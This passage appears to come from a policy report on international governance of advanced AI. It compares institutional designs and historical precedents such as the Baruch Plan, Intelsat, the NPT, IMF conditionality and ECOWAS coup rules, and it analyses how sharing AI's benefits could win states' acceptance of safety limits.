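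Bostrom would divide the work between markets and governments. Under his "open global investment" plan, AGI companies would have shareholders around the world. The host government would regulate safety, and other governments could regulate AI products sold in their own countries. The plan relies on existing company and property law, and private investors could pay for it. Rival powers that owned shares would have something to lose if they attacked or undermined the company.

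Bostrom accepts that ownership would be unequal, but argues that it would be more unequal under a purely American project. He uses the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same amount and close to 1 when one person has everything. He estimates it at about 0.96 for a project that all Americans owned equally and nobody else owned, and at 0.90 to 0.92 for share ownership worldwide. The improvement is modest, and these figures measure influence only if votes follow ownership.

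Sharing a company's profits widely might not spread control of it. Bostrom's example has three classes of share, which all pay profits but carry 1, 10 and 1,000 votes respectively. Suppose a company issued 999 ordinary shares and one share of the top class, each paying the same. The owner of the top share would receive 0.1% of the profits and outvote everyone else combined, by 1,000 votes to 999. Bostrom stresses that the numbers are only illustrative and that he would like votes to be widely spread. But in his example, only citizens of countries that accept a framework for responsible AI can hold the two stronger classes, and he suggests giving the top class to "key parties" as founder shares.

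Equal votes would not ensure that a country could stop the company from releasing a model, because shareholders usually elect a company's directors and leave them to decide what to sell. A single country might also own no more than about 20% of the company, so it would need allies among the other shareholders to replace the board. The company might release the model before they could do so.

Foreign owners could also lose their influence when they most needed it. Bostrom notes that the US government can cap foreign ownership of defence companies and restrict foreign investors' votes and access to information. The more AGI mattered to American security, the stronger the case for applying such rules to its developers. Foreigners might then keep their dividends but have no say over how the armed forces used the technology.

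On their own, shares are a much better claim to income than to control. Even the income depends on the host respecting foreign owners' property, so Bostrom suggests treaties, data centres in several countries and a kill switch that foreign governments could use together. For instance, the data centres might stop if two thirds of the countries with keys withheld their approval. The keys would give those countries real power, but a country could hold one without owning any shares.

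The model does offer a check inside the host country, because a company can refuse to build what its government wants and the government can forbid the company from selling a product. But the check is uneven, since American law allows the president to make companies give priority to government orders.

### One central body or many

The wider dispute over centralisation predates these plans. *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (Peter Cihon, Matthijs Maas and Luke Kemp, 2020) used the history of other international agreements to compare one central AI organisation with several smaller ones.

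A central body would have more authority and duplicate less work. Small countries would not need to send experts to a dozen separate negotiations. A central body could also prevent forum-shopping, in which a government takes an issue to whichever body is most likely to give the answer it wants. In the 1980s, for example, the United States and other rich countries pushed for stronger patent and copyright rules in trade talks after developing countries had resisted them at the UN's intellectual property agency. Forum-shopping can also help weaker countries when a powerful state has blocked them elsewhere.

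The case against a central body is that it would be slow, and hard to fix if its founders designed it badly. It might also have to weaken its rules to attract enough members. World trade talks slowed as more countries joined. The first round, in 1947, involved 23 countries and took about seven months, while the round that began in 1986 involved more than 100 and took over seven years. A government or industry could also capture a central body, gaining control of the organisation meant to restrain it. If there were several bodies and one was captured, the others could still object, unless the same state dominated them all.

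Cihon, Maas and Kemp thought that a well-designed central body could be beneficial but that being stuck with a bad one might be worse than fragmentation. They expected fragmentation to persist for the time being, and it has.

The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025) argues for one system centred on the United Nations. The conference is an organisation based in Beijing, and experts from China and several other countries contributed to the paper. They warn that a gap in one country's rules could endanger everyone. They also cite a UN count of participation in seven major AI governance initiatives. Only 7 of the UN's 193 members had joined all seven, and 118 had joined none.

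These figures show that the current system excludes most countries, but not that a single body would work. The World Internet Conference report itself observes that advanced countries care most about frontier research, competitive advantage and security, while developing countries want access to the technology and help in using it. Governments would bring those differences into a central organisation, where they could delay safety decisions.

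The best arrangement may therefore be different for each danger. An accident can begin wherever the rules are weakest, which favours common safety standards with no gaps for a careless developer to exploit. But concentrated power is more dangerous when one body holds every means of control, so there is reason to leave control of chips, models and votes with several parties.

### A safe model that gives one state a lasting military lead

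Suppose an American company builds a model that passes every safety review. It obeys its operators, is hard to steal and refuses to help criminals. But releasing it to the US armed forces would give the United States a military lead that no other country could close.

In Ho and colleagues' scheme, the Commission could publish a warning but could not block the release. The Governance Organization could object only if the United States had also signed an agreement limiting military AI. The Collaborative might offer other countries a model of their own, but one strong enough to close the gap could be too dangerous to share.

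Belfield's American regulator could stop the release, but it would have little reason to object to an American advantage. The International AI Agency would find that the company had met its standards. Under the atomic agency's statute, its help must not further any military purpose. Belfield models the AI agency's mandate on that statute but replaces the military condition with a ban on "unsafe or insecure" AI, so a safe and secure weapon would pass.

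If the allied project had built the model, its members could protest or leave, and those that make chip equipment could threaten to withhold it. But the United States would still have the model. Belfield also describes chips that would need approval from several parties before starting a large training run. Those parties could have blocked the training run if they had foreseen what the model would do.

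Under Bostrom's model, the US government could order the company to supply the armed forces. Foreign shareholders could ask the directors to refuse, but the government could restrict those shareholders' votes. Other governments could ban the company's AI at home, but this would not affect its military use. Their only strong response would be to shut down the data centres with the shared kill switch, or to seize those on their own territory.

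If its founders gave it authority over military advantage as well as safety, a central UN organisation could object. But if it needed the Security Council to enforce its decision, the United States could veto enforcement. MacAskill's combined project would do better as long as the treaty included his founders' rule, though China would still have no vote.

Giving safety its own institution protects safety decisions from disputes over power, but it does not ensure that another body can act when a safe model threatens the balance of power. One solution would be to require approval from two independent bodies before release, one responsible for safety and the other for power concentration. Either could block a model without being overruled by the other, so a dispute over military or economic advantage could delay a release but could not overturn a safety pause.

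The second body's job would be much harder. No standard test can show whether a military lead will last, and reviewers would need to compare secret weapons programmes. They would also need the leading state to accept their verdict when it had the most to gain from ignoring them.

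## Have international bodies restrained the states and companies that dominate them?

A body that judged whether an AI model threatened the balance of power would need the leading state to accept rulings against it. Supporters think good rules can achieve this, while critics expect the strongest member to take control of the body or ignore it. Governments have used international rules against dominant states, small groups that seize power in their own countries, and very large companies, with mixed results.

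### The 1946 plan for atomic energy

In early 1946 the United States was the only country with atomic bombs. Dean Acheson, a senior State Department official, led a committee on how to control them. David Lilienthal, the head of a public power company, led the committee's advisers, who included Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who had run the laboratory that designed the bomb.

*The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* (1946) rejected a treaty banning atomic bombs and relying on inspectors to catch violations. It proposed that an Atomic Development Authority under the United Nations do all the dangerous work itself. The authority would control uranium and thorium supplies, run the plants that made bomb material and carry out any research on explosives. Countries would do the safer work under licence, including most research and operating some kinds of power reactor.

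The advisers faced the same problem as MacAskill, because each of the authority's plants would be in some country's territory. They accepted that no UN guard could hold off the host country's army. The authority would therefore spread its plants and stockpiles among several countries. If one country seized those on its territory, the others could take over theirs and be no worse off. The authority would also keep stocks of bomb material small. The advisers estimated that a country would need at least a year after a seizure to make enough bombs to affect a war, and the seizure would warn everyone else.

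Like the atomic plan, MacAskill's plan spreads facilities across countries, with half of the computing power outside the United States. But it cannot provide the atomic plan's year of warning, because a trained model is useful as soon as someone can run it. The atomic plan also relied on a fairly clear line between dangerous and safe work, whereas the same AI chips can do both.

The advisers anticipated today's worry that a global safety authority would hold too much power. They wanted to leave as much as possible in national and private hands, because they feared that concentrating so much power in one body might make "the price of security seem too high".

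They also explained why the United States might agree. It would lose its monopoly anyway, probably within five to twenty years. The plants would move into international hands in stages, and some would remain on American soil throughout, so the United States would still be ahead if the plan collapsed halfway. This reassured Americans but gave the Soviet Union a reason to be suspicious.

### How Baruch changed the plan, and why it failed

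Bernard Baruch, a financier chosen by President Harry Truman, presented the proposal to the UN on 14 June 1946. His speech, published as *The Baruch Plan* (1946), kept the international authority and the plan to spread out its plants, and its main addition was punishment for violations. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory, the earlier version had relied on openness and cooperation rather than immediate penalties.

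Baruch wanted penalties for offences such as secretly making bomb material or seizing one of the authority's plants. The UN Charter allowed such penalties only if the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China all agreed, so Baruch proposed that no country could use its veto to protect a violator. Under his plan, the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its existing ones once the controls were working.

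The Soviet Union wanted the opposite order. Smith (1946), the US ambassador in Moscow, reported that the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, had proposed to ban the making and use of atomic weapons and to destroy existing ones. Baruch's plan would have required the Soviet Union to admit inspectors while the Americans still had bombs. The Soviet Union would also have had no veto over punishment by a UN in which most members sided with the United States. Gromyko's proposal would have required the Americans to give up their bombs with no proven way to check whether anyone else was building them.

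The online essay *you need to know about the baruch plan* recounts that talks on the plan dragged on until the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949. The UN commission closed in 1952. The International Atomic Energy Agency, founded in 1957, inspects nuclear sites but does not own the world's dangerous plants.

Better terms might not have saved the plan. Documents in the University of Maryland Digital Archive's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy* show that Stalin and his foreign minister, Molotov, did not necessarily think an agreement was possible or even desirable. The authority was never created, so we can't know whether it would have restrained the United States. The episode does show how hard it is to found such a body while one country is ahead, because the leader wants safeguards before it gives anything up and its rival does not want to wait.

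### How the United States gave up its majority in Intelsat

The United States gave up control of Intelsat, the satellite organisation that inspired MacAskill's "Intelsat for AGI". Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) tells the history. The United States, several European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia founded Intelsat in 1964 under interim agreements. Votes depended on expected use of the system, so the United States, the biggest user of international telephone lines, began with 60.1%.

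New members could receive no more than 17% of the votes between them, and the founders' shares would shrink in proportion. According to Forethought, this guaranteed the United States at least 50.5%. (The figures don't quite fit, because reducing 60.1% by 17% gives 49.9%. Other histories put the first American share at 61%, which would give a minimum of 50.6%.)

Fourteen kinds of important decision needed the American votes plus another 12.5%. For some of these, including budgets and launches, the extra share fell to 8.5% if members had not agreed after 60 days. Canada, Australia and Japan together had exactly 8.5%, so with their support the United States could overrule every European member on those decisions after 60 days, but it could not act alone.

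The interim agreements also required the United States to call a conference on permanent ones. Talks began in 1969, and the new terms took effect in 1973.

| | From 1964 | From 1973 |
|---|---|---|
| US share of votes | 60.1% at first, with a guaranteed majority | No more than 40% |
| Day-to-day management | Comsat, an American company | Intelsat itself, after a transition until 1979 |
| Separate regional systems | Not allowed | Allowed under a set procedure |

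In return for sharing control, the United States quickly got much of what it wanted. Intelsat launched its first satellite in 1965 and covered the whole world by 1969, in time to broadcast the moon landing. The United States also chose the technology. The telephone company AT&T had planned lower-orbit satellites, mainly to serve rich countries. The US government preferred satellites that stay above one point on the Earth, which needed cheaper ground stations and could reach the developing countries it hoped to win over from the Soviet Union. A Soviet rival, Intersputnik, began in 1971 but remained small.

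Intelsat is good evidence that a dominant state will sometimes keep a promise to accept less power. But the United States gave up fairly little by making that promise. Its negotiators expected the American technical lead to shrink, so they traded later influence for control of the early decisions. The American armed forces also built their own satellites outside Intelsat, so the organisation never governed the most sensitive uses.

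American power came from rockets as well as votes. In the early 1970s, France and West Germany needed an American rocket to launch Symphonie, their experimental communications satellite. The United States agreed only on the condition that they not use the satellite to compete commercially with Intelsat. European governments responded by developing the Ariane rocket.

MacAskill hopes to repeat the Intelsat bargain with AGI, but Forethought acknowledges that the United States might be less willing to trade away later influence if its lead were growing. Intelsat is therefore a better precedent for a project that starts while several countries are close behind the United States.

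The organisation lasted until 2001, when its members privatised it. Fibre-optic cables and regional satellites had taken much of its business, and the end of the Cold War had removed one of the United States' main reasons for supporting it.

### The Security Council veto

The UN Charter gave its five strongest members permanent privileges, unlike Intelsat, whose founders set a time limit on the strongest member's privileges. The Security Council can impose binding measures if nine of its 15 members vote in favour and none of the permanent five votes against. Each of the five can also block any change to the Charter, so none can lose its veto without its consent.

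The United States and Russia have both vetoed UN Security Council resolutions about their own conduct. In June 1986 the International Court of Justice, the UN's highest court, ruled that the United States had broken international law by supporting armed rebels in Nicaragua and mining its harbours. That October, the United States vetoed a resolution urging it to comply with the ruling. Eleven members voted for the resolution and three abstained. In February 2022 Russia vetoed a resolution condemning its invasion of Ukraine. The vote was again 11 to 1, with three abstentions.

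Since April 2022, the General Assembly has met to debate each new veto. That makes a veto more embarrassing but does not overturn it.

Defenders of the veto argue that the great powers would not have joined without it, and that an organisation they had all left would restrain nobody. They may be right, but the veto also lets the United States and China block action against themselves, and those are the countries over which a body concerned with AI would most need authority.

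### Two classes of members in the non-proliferation treaty

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), in force since 1970, also treats its members unequally. It recognises as nuclear-weapon states only the five countries that had tested a bomb before 1967, which are also the five with vetoes on the UN Security Council. All other members promise never to acquire the bomb and must accept inspections. The five promise to negotiate disarmament "in good faith", but the treaty sets no deadline.

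The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has constrained the states it bars from having nuclear weapons much more than the five it allows to keep them. More than 30 countries have explored nuclear weapons, but only nine have them today. The five have cut their combined stockpiles a great deal since the 1980s, but mostly through agreements between Washington and Moscow and decisions by individual governments. The last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons expired in February 2026.

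Coe and Vaynman (2015) argue in *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* that the United States and the Soviet Union helped create the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty because it served them both. The spread of nuclear weapons had disrupted their alliances, as France became more independent of the United States and China broke with the Soviet Union. Each superpower wanted to keep its allies from getting nuclear weapons, but neither wanted to restrain its allies while the other armed its own. By working together, each could restrain its allies without that risk, and they could share the burden of enforcement.

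Coercing every country that wanted a bomb would have been too expensive even for two superpowers, so most countries had to comply willingly. They would do so only if they expected their neighbours to be restrained too. Coe and Vaynman found evidence that the superpowers colluded in how they negotiated the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and tested the theory on data about how the superpowers reacted when states refused to join or broke the rules. They conclude that the treaty substantially reduced the spread of nuclear weapons.

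The historian Leopoldo Nuti disputes part of this account in *Article Review Forum 68* (2017). He gives more weight to Soviet fears of a nuclear-armed West Germany, and to the need for two equally vulnerable superpowers to stabilise Europe. He adds that both superpowers put wider strategy ahead of non-proliferation when the two goals conflicted. In the same forum, Hal Brands quotes the US defence secretary Harold Brown as saying that the United States still objected to Pakistan's nuclear programme but would "set that aside for the time being".

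Whichever explanation is right, the treaty probably made a nuclear accident or war less likely by limiting the number of nuclear states. It did so by protecting a form of power concentration, in which five countries kept weapons that they denied to everyone else. MIRI's draft treaty for AI is less unequal on paper, because the United States and China would also have to stop developing more advanced AI. But they would start as its only council members and might one day decide together who could resume.

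The NPT's history also shows that temporary arrangements can become permanent. The treaty was due to last 25 years, which gave countries without the bomb some leverage over those that had it. That leverage largely disappeared in 1995, when the members extended the treaty indefinitely. The Quincy Institute's *Prospects and Problems for Reinvigorating Superpower Nuclear Cooperation* (2026) warns that rivalry between the United States, China and Russia is now eroding the cooperation on which non-proliferation depended.

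### What powerful states do when the stakes are high

Voting rules describe only part of a strong state's influence. *Informal governance in international organizations* (Stone, 2013) distinguishes three kinds of power. Formal power consists of votes, vetoes and seats on committees. Informal power is the ability to get a result by bypassing normal procedures, for instance by lobbying an organisation's senior staff. A state has structural power when it can do well outside the organisation and its departure would leave the other members worse off.

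Stone argues that international institutions rest on an unwritten bargain. In ordinary times everyone follows the formal rules, which give weaker states more say than their power alone would. When a powerful state's vital interests are at stake, the others let it take temporary control, because it could otherwise leave. A state with good alternatives to the institution cannot convincingly promise to obey a rule that would badly hurt it.

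A simple inequality captures the difficulty. Let L be what a state loses by obeying a decision, M the value it gets from the organisation, and r the chance that disobeying would cost it that value. Ignoring other penalties, the state obeys only if

L < r × M

If M is 100 and r is 20%, the state will obey a decision if it loses less than 20 by doing so. Raising r to 100% would increase that limit to 100. But if a permanent military lead in AI is worth 1,000 to the state, no threat of expulsion will make it give up that lead.

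Stone's *Controlling Institutions* tests its theory mainly on the International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to countries in financial trouble. The United States has about 17% of the votes, which is formally enough to block the biggest decisions, which need 85%, but not to approve a loan on its own. Stone combined interviews and archives with the Fund's records of which loan conditions it had enforced, changed or waived. He expected the Fund to make exceptions for countries that mattered to the United States when those countries urgently needed money. He concludes that formal rules govern ordinary lending, but that leading states take control when the stakes are high.

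Stone also sees limits on this behaviour. If a powerful state interferes too often, weaker members stop trusting the organisation, which makes it less useful to the powerful state as well. He thinks the IMF has already lost much of its legitimacy in developing countries for this reason.

Mareike Kleine, writing in the journal issue that Stone introduced, offers an explanation other than power for why states bend the rules. She found that governments making European Union law often depart from the official voting rules to help a member facing serious trouble at home, whether or not that member is powerful.

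Stone argues that courts are harder to manipulate than executives because judges must give legal reasons, and he uses the World Trade Organization's system for settling disputes as an example. The United States later refused to approve new judges for that system's appeals body, which has therefore been unable to hear cases since December 2019. A government that loses a case can now avoid a binding ruling by appealing. An AI tribunal whose members needed every government's approval would have the same weakness.

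### African rules against coups

The African Union and the Economic Community of West African States (ECOWAS) try to restrain small groups within states. Both suspend governments that take power by force, and ECOWAS has also used trade sanctions and troops. The African Union's charter on democracy also bars coup leaders from the elections meant to restore civilian rule.

Military intervention in West Africa has worked when it came quickly. In January 2017, President Yahya Jammeh of the Gambia refused to leave office after losing an election. Troops from the regional bloc ECOWAS crossed the border, and Jammeh went into exile within days. In December 2025, soldiers in Benin announced on television that they had overthrown the president. Nigerian aircraft attacked them, ECOWAS sent troops, and the coup failed.

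Suspension seldom removed soldiers once they had secured power. Five ECOWAS countries had seven successful coups between August 2020 and November 2025: two each in Mali and Burkina Faso, and one each in Guinea, Niger and Guinea-Bissau.

Quick News Africa's *ECOWAS suspends Mali, insists on election* (2021) reports that ECOWAS suspended Mali after its second coup and insisted on the election planned for February 2022. The junta did not hold it. In 2023 ECOWAS threatened to use force in Niger and imposed severe sanctions, but it never sent troops and lifted most of the sanctions in February 2024. Mali, Burkina Faso and Niger left the organisation in January 2025. By August 2026, Africa Confidential's *Ecowas* was reporting that Ghana's envoy wanted ECOWAS countries to work with the three countries' military governments against insurgents.

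Other coup leaders became elected presidents. General Brice Oligui Nguema of Gabon took power in 2023 and won an election in April 2025. The African Union readmitted the country that month, despite its rule against coup leaders standing in elections. Mamadi Doumbouya, who led Guinea's coup in 2021, won an election in December 2025. *Cédéao : Mamadi Doumbouya estime que «les sanctions ne sont pas la solution»* (Kossonou, 2026) reports that he told other leaders at the ECOWAS summit in July 2026 that sanctions were not the answer to military regimes. *Porté à la tête de la conférence des chefs d'État* (Traore, 2026) reports that Senegal's president, Bassirou Diomaye Faye, took over as chair at the same summit and spoke of democratic decline and a resurgence of coups.

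Guinea-Bissau's army seized power on 26 November 2025. Ndong (2026) reports in *Guinée-Bissau : un an après le putsch, les militaires verrouillent le pouvoir* that a year later the army still ruled, had postponed the promised elections indefinitely and was increasing repression.

The rules may still have had some effect despite these outcomes. Fear of suspension may have discouraged coups that were never attempted, and pressure may explain why some juntas held elections. But the clear successes depended on neighbours who were stronger than the people they opposed and could act before those people controlled the state. A group that used advanced AI to take over a great power would face no such neighbours.

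### European money with conditions

The European Union uses financial pressure to restrain its members. Under an older procedure, it can suspend the voting rights of a member that undermines democracy, but only if all the other governments first agree that the breach is serious and persistent. Hungary and Poland, both accused of weakening their courts, could protect each other by refusing to agree. The EU began the procedure against Poland in 2017 and Hungary in 2018, but never reached a vote on sanctions against either.

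A regulation in force since 2021 avoids this problem. It allows the EU to withhold funds when failures in the rule of law threaten its budget, and it requires the support of only 55% of member states, representing at least 65% of the population. In December 2022 governments used it to suspend €6.3 billion for Hungary. The European Commission, the EU's executive, held back much more under separate rules.

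The pressure had some effect. Hungary passed laws in 2023 that strengthened the independence of its judges, and that December the Commission made about €10 billion available again. It did so the day before a summit at which Hungary's prime minister, Viktor Orbán, could have vetoed membership talks with Ukraine. The European Parliament suspected a political deal and took the Commission to court.

Orbán still refused to meet the remaining conditions. Suspended money expires after two years, so Hungary permanently lost about €1 billion at the end of 2024 and a similar sum a year later. Voters removed Orbán in April 2026, after the opposition leader, Péter Magyar, campaigned on recovering the funds. Poland's money also began to flow freely only after voters changed the government in 2023. The EU made concentrating power more expensive for both governments, but voters removed them from office.

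So the method works best where voters can still replace their rulers and the country needs the money. The EU could not use it against Germany, which pays in more than it receives. An AI body would need to control something the leading states could not easily replace. Dutch chip-making machines might work for a time, since both American and Chinese developers depend on advanced chips.

### The global minimum tax

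Large companies can play governments off against one another by moving profits to wherever taxes are lowest. In 2021 more than 130 countries agreed on a minimum tax of 15% for multinational groups with annual revenue of at least €750 million.

The system was designed so that a company could not avoid the tax by finding one friendly government. A group that earns €100 million in a country that taxes it at 5% owes another €10 million, leaving aside some allowances. The low-tax country has the first chance to collect this. If it does not, the country where the group has its headquarters can, and if that country also declines, other countries where the group operates can.

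The United States helped negotiate the agreement, but Congress never adopted it. On returning to office in January 2025, Trump declared that it had no force in the United States. Congress then considered a tax on investors from countries that applied the new rules to American companies. In June the other members of the G7, a group of rich democracies, agreed to exempt multinationals with American parent companies from the two backup taxes, and Congress dropped its threat.

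The wider group of countries accepted the exemption in January 2026. In principle any country with a strong enough tax system can qualify, but at the start only the United States did. Under the American rules, unlike the global ones, a company can partly offset low taxes in one country against higher taxes in another.

All three makers of the strongest publicly available AI models belong to American groups, so the exemption covers the kind of company an AI agreement would most need to restrain. The exemption also fits Stone's theory closely, because the United States had a good outside option and could hurt other countries, which changed the rules to avoid that harm.

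But part of the agreement survived. Groups based outside the United States still face all its rules, and any country can still charge American companies the 15% minimum on profits they earn within its borders. Foreign governments lost the right to tax the profits American groups earn in other countries. If AI rules follow the same pattern, conditions on selling a model in Europe or India would last longer than an international right to stop its training in California. Such conditions might limit a company's commercial power, but they would not prevent an accident during training or stop the company from selling the model to its own country's armed forces.

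### What would settle the dispute

The most informative case would be one where an international body ruled against its strongest member on an issue that member cared about intensely, and the member obeyed even though it could have refused with few consequences. None of the cases above meets all these conditions. Intelsat comes closest, but the United States had agreed to the renegotiation in advance and expected to lose influence anyway.

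If powerful states usually obey an international body, that could mean the body has asked very little of them. They tend to join only bodies they expect to find acceptable, and officials may avoid decisions they think a powerful member will ignore. Besides counting how often states obey, researchers would need to compare decisions by how much the state stood to lose, as Stone did with exceptions to IMF loan conditions, and include proposals that officials dropped before a vote.

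Critics predict that such a comparison would show compliance falling steeply as the stakes rise, however well the rules are designed. Supporters predict a slower fall where the founders had spread physical control among members, let a majority act without the accused state's consent, or given weaker members something the strongest could not replace.

Governments could also test an AI body before anyone has built AGI. The United States or China could let foreign inspectors into a frontier laboratory and agree to publish what they found. The founders of a joint project could rehearse a shutdown that the host did not control, or require the host to delay a valuable training run after losing a vote. Compliance would be only modest evidence that a government would obey the body later, because the stakes would still be far lower than with AGI. A refusal would be stronger evidence that it would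 not, and the other members would have that evidence while they could still withhold their money and equipment.

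## How sharing AI's benefits could win acceptance of safety limits

Benefit-sharing gives states that accept limits on AI part of its gains, as resources, access to models or money, whereas withholding money and equipment punishes states that reject those limits. A government will weigh the reward against what it gives up by accepting and what it could get by refusing.

### When a state would join

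In the simplest terms, a state has reason to join an agreement if

B + S − C > O

For a state to join the agreement, the shared benefits, B, must be worth more to it than O + C − S. O is its outside option, meaning what it can expect if it stays out, C is what it loses from the safety restriction, and S is the safety it gains from the agreement. O includes any safety the state would enjoy without joining because other countries restrained themselves.

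Three countries might face very different sums. The numbers are invented, but the units are the same for all three.

| Country | Safety gained (S) | Cost of restriction (C) | Outside option (O) | Benefits needed (B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No frontier AI | 4 | 1 | 4 | More than 1 |
| Middle power that makes chip equipment | 5 | 8 | 3 | More than 6 |
| Rival frontier state | 30 | 20 | 60 | More than 50 |

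A country without frontier AI gives up little by accepting safety limits, because it has no advanced developers to restrain. But it would be just as safe if only other countries signed, so it needs a small reward to join.

The equipment maker, which might be the Netherlands, would lose sales to countries outside the agreement. If it refused to join, it would gain less safety from other countries' limits, because the agreement would work badly without control over its machines. For the same reason, it could demand much more than 6 units.

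If the rival frontier state has a 20% chance of winning a race for a prize worth 300 units, staying out is worth 60 units to it. If the founders offered every country 3 units, only the country without frontier AI would join. In their review of treaty proposals, Scholefield and colleagues likewise describe benefit-sharing mainly as a way to attract states behind the frontier.

Promised benefits are also worth less to the rival if it doubts they will arrive. If it sees only a 50% chance, the founders must promise more than 100 units instead of 50. Alternatively, they could try to change the other terms. Better evidence of danger would raise S, narrower limits would lower C, and chip controls would lower O, though the rival would regard them as coercion.

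### Why money may not move a rival

The online essay *Sharing the AI Windfall* distinguishes benefit-sharing, which leaves the balance of power roughly as it was, from power-sharing, which makes the recipient significantly stronger. It argues that benefits alone probably wouldn't persuade China to stop developing extremely advanced AI, because the United States might break the deal once it was far enough ahead, and China would then have given up its own programme for nothing. To get such a large concession, the United States might have to share control of its best models or provide technology that strengthens China's defences.

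The essay suggests moving in small, reversible steps. For instance, China could halt its programme without dismantling it, and restart if the Americans cheated. Each side could also place valuable resources with a third party and lose them if it broke the agreement. But these methods might stop working if one country's AI became so powerful that the country would face almost no consequences for breaking its promises.

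A rival might accept a modest guaranteed share of AI's benefits rather than gamble on winning them all. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that the United States and China would each prefer a guaranteed 20% of power and resources to a 20% chance of all of them. This is plausible if each additional gain matters less than the one before. For example, if the value of a share is its square root, a guaranteed 20% is worth about 0.45, while a 20% chance of everything is worth 0.20. Even a guaranteed 4% would be worth as much as the gamble.

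That reasoning applies better to wealth than to power. A country with 4% of the world's military strength might have no security if its rival held the other 96%. The bargain also has to come early, because once superintelligence exists, the winner no longer has an incentive to share.

### Three kinds of sharing

*Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning et al., 2025), a report from the Centre for the Governance of AI, divides benefit-sharing into development resources, access to AI systems, and money. These forms differ considerably in how much control the provider has over the benefit and how dangerous it is to share.

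| What states share | Who controls it afterwards | Can the provider withdraw it? | Does it spread dangerous capability? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Development resources | The recipient, except for rented computing | Rented computing, yes; delivered chips and knowledge, hardly | Most directly, because recipients can build their own models |
| Access to models | The provider, unless it releases the weights | Online access, yes; released weights, no | Somewhat through online access, much more through released weights |
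| Money | The recipient, once it arrives | Only future payments | Least, though it can buy chips and skills |

Development resources include compute, data, training methods and skilled people. They offer the best chance of an independent AI industry, but each is of limited use without the others. A country with chips may lack engineers, and many engineers emigrate. In 2022, only a fifth of the AI researchers trained in India reportedly stayed there. Renting out computing power is less risky than delivering chips, because the cloud company can cut off access and could check whether a customer was training a dangerous model.

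Access to finished models saves countries the cost of building them. In January 2025 a ChatGPT Plus subscription cost $20 a month, at least a fifth of the average income in low-income countries, so a subsidy could help a great deal. If people use the model over the internet, its owner can filter requests and block users. *Sharing the AI Windfall* suggests other precautions, such as offering models that are one to three generations old or that only do a narrow job like healthcare. These reduce the danger but also make the offer less valuable.

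Money is the most flexible benefit. One proposal, the Windfall Clause, asks AI companies to promise in advance to give away part of any extraordinarily large profits. Such promises may not last. OpenAI originally capped its investors' returns and assigned anything above the cap to its non-profit parent, but replaced this arrangement in 2025. Governments have a poor record too. In 2023, only five of 31 rich countries exceeded the United Nations target of giving 0.7% of national income in aid.

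Sharing chips or training methods with a rival could make a race more likely by helping it catch up. In the model in *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a lagging country that is weaker or only moderately hostile uses a risky technology only if it catches up with the leader. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) finds that mutual restraint benefits two AI powers but lasts only while each still has time to respond to a secret advance by the other, and that closely matched countries have less time. Sharing money or monitored access to finished models would narrow the gap less than sharing chips or training methods.

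In every case, the provider's power to withdraw benefits gives recipients a reason to keep complying, but it also leaves them vulnerable to the provider's decisions. Giving up that power would make recipients more independent and reduce the provider's influence over what they do next.

### Bargains and justice

Some supporters of benefit-sharing want to use it to persuade countries to accept safety limits. Others believe that poorer countries are owed a share of AI's gains whether or not they accept any limits.

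Only sharing limited to members can satisfy the joining condition, because an unconditional benefit adds equally to the value of joining and of staying out. If a global fund gives 3 units to every country without frontier AI, joining is worth 4 + 3 − 1 = 6 to such a country and staying out is worth 4 + 3 = 7, so it takes the money and stays out. If only members received the 3 units, joining would still be worth 6 but staying out would be worth 4, so the country would join.

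In *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing*, Wiaterek and Snoeij (2025) object that bargains designed around American interests may concentrate power further. Developing countries would have to choose between American and Chinese suppliers, and might never gain much control over the technology. They cite global health, where poorer countries have provided genetic resources for research but have usually not received the resulting products in return.

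A provider could also make its offer look generous by first making refusal worse. Dennis and colleagues warn that a frontier state could impose new trade controls and then offer to relax them. If the controls cut the first country's outside option from 4 units to 2, the country would join even without receiving any benefits, since joining would leave it with 4 − 1 = 3 units. It would still be worse off than before the controls. Later, once its hospitals or tax offices relied on foreign AI, the provider could threaten to withdraw the AI too.

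The case for bargains is that they give rich countries a selfish reason to keep paying, and the record on aid suggests that generosity alone may not last. Governments could also combine bargains with unconditional aid. Dennis and colleagues recommend starting immediately with low-risk help such as internet infrastructure and AI tools for health and farming. Countries could receive this help without conditions, but get access to the strongest models only if they accepted safety limits.

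Wiaterek and Snoeij would rather increase poorer countries' bargaining power. They suggest that India, the largest open market for big technology companies, might demand better terms for other countries as well as itself. But India might instead bargain only for itself.

### What the Gulf chip deals bought

A deal in the Gulf shows what concessions access to advanced AI can secure. In April 2024, Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, with the support of the American and Emirati governments. G42 had agreed to remove Chinese equipment from its systems. The companies also made commitments on security and responsible AI, but announced no limit on the models G42 could train.

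A larger deal followed in May 2025, when Donald Trump visited the United Arab Emirates (UAE). The two governments announced a large data centre campus in Abu Dhabi, and a preliminary agreement would have let the UAE import up to 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year. The UAE promised to bring its national security rules closer to American ones and to keep the technology from unauthorised users. It also agreed to build or finance data centres in the United States at least as powerful as those in the UAE. In November 2025 the US Commerce Department authorised G42 and the Saudi company Humain to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips if they met security and reporting requirements.

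The United States loosened its export controls on the UAE again on 10 July 2026. Freifeld (2026), in *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment*, reports that the change also covered commercial satellites and spacecraft, and links it to the UAE's growing role in American strategy towards Iran.

These deals secured strategic alignment and protection against diversion, the transfer of chips to people the United States does not want to have them. That protection may slightly reduce the number of dangerous projects. But none of the announced terms limits the size of a training run or requires developers to test whether they could lose control of a model. The deals might even increase accident risk, since Dennis and colleagues list the UAE among the countries where companies were pursuing frontier AI.

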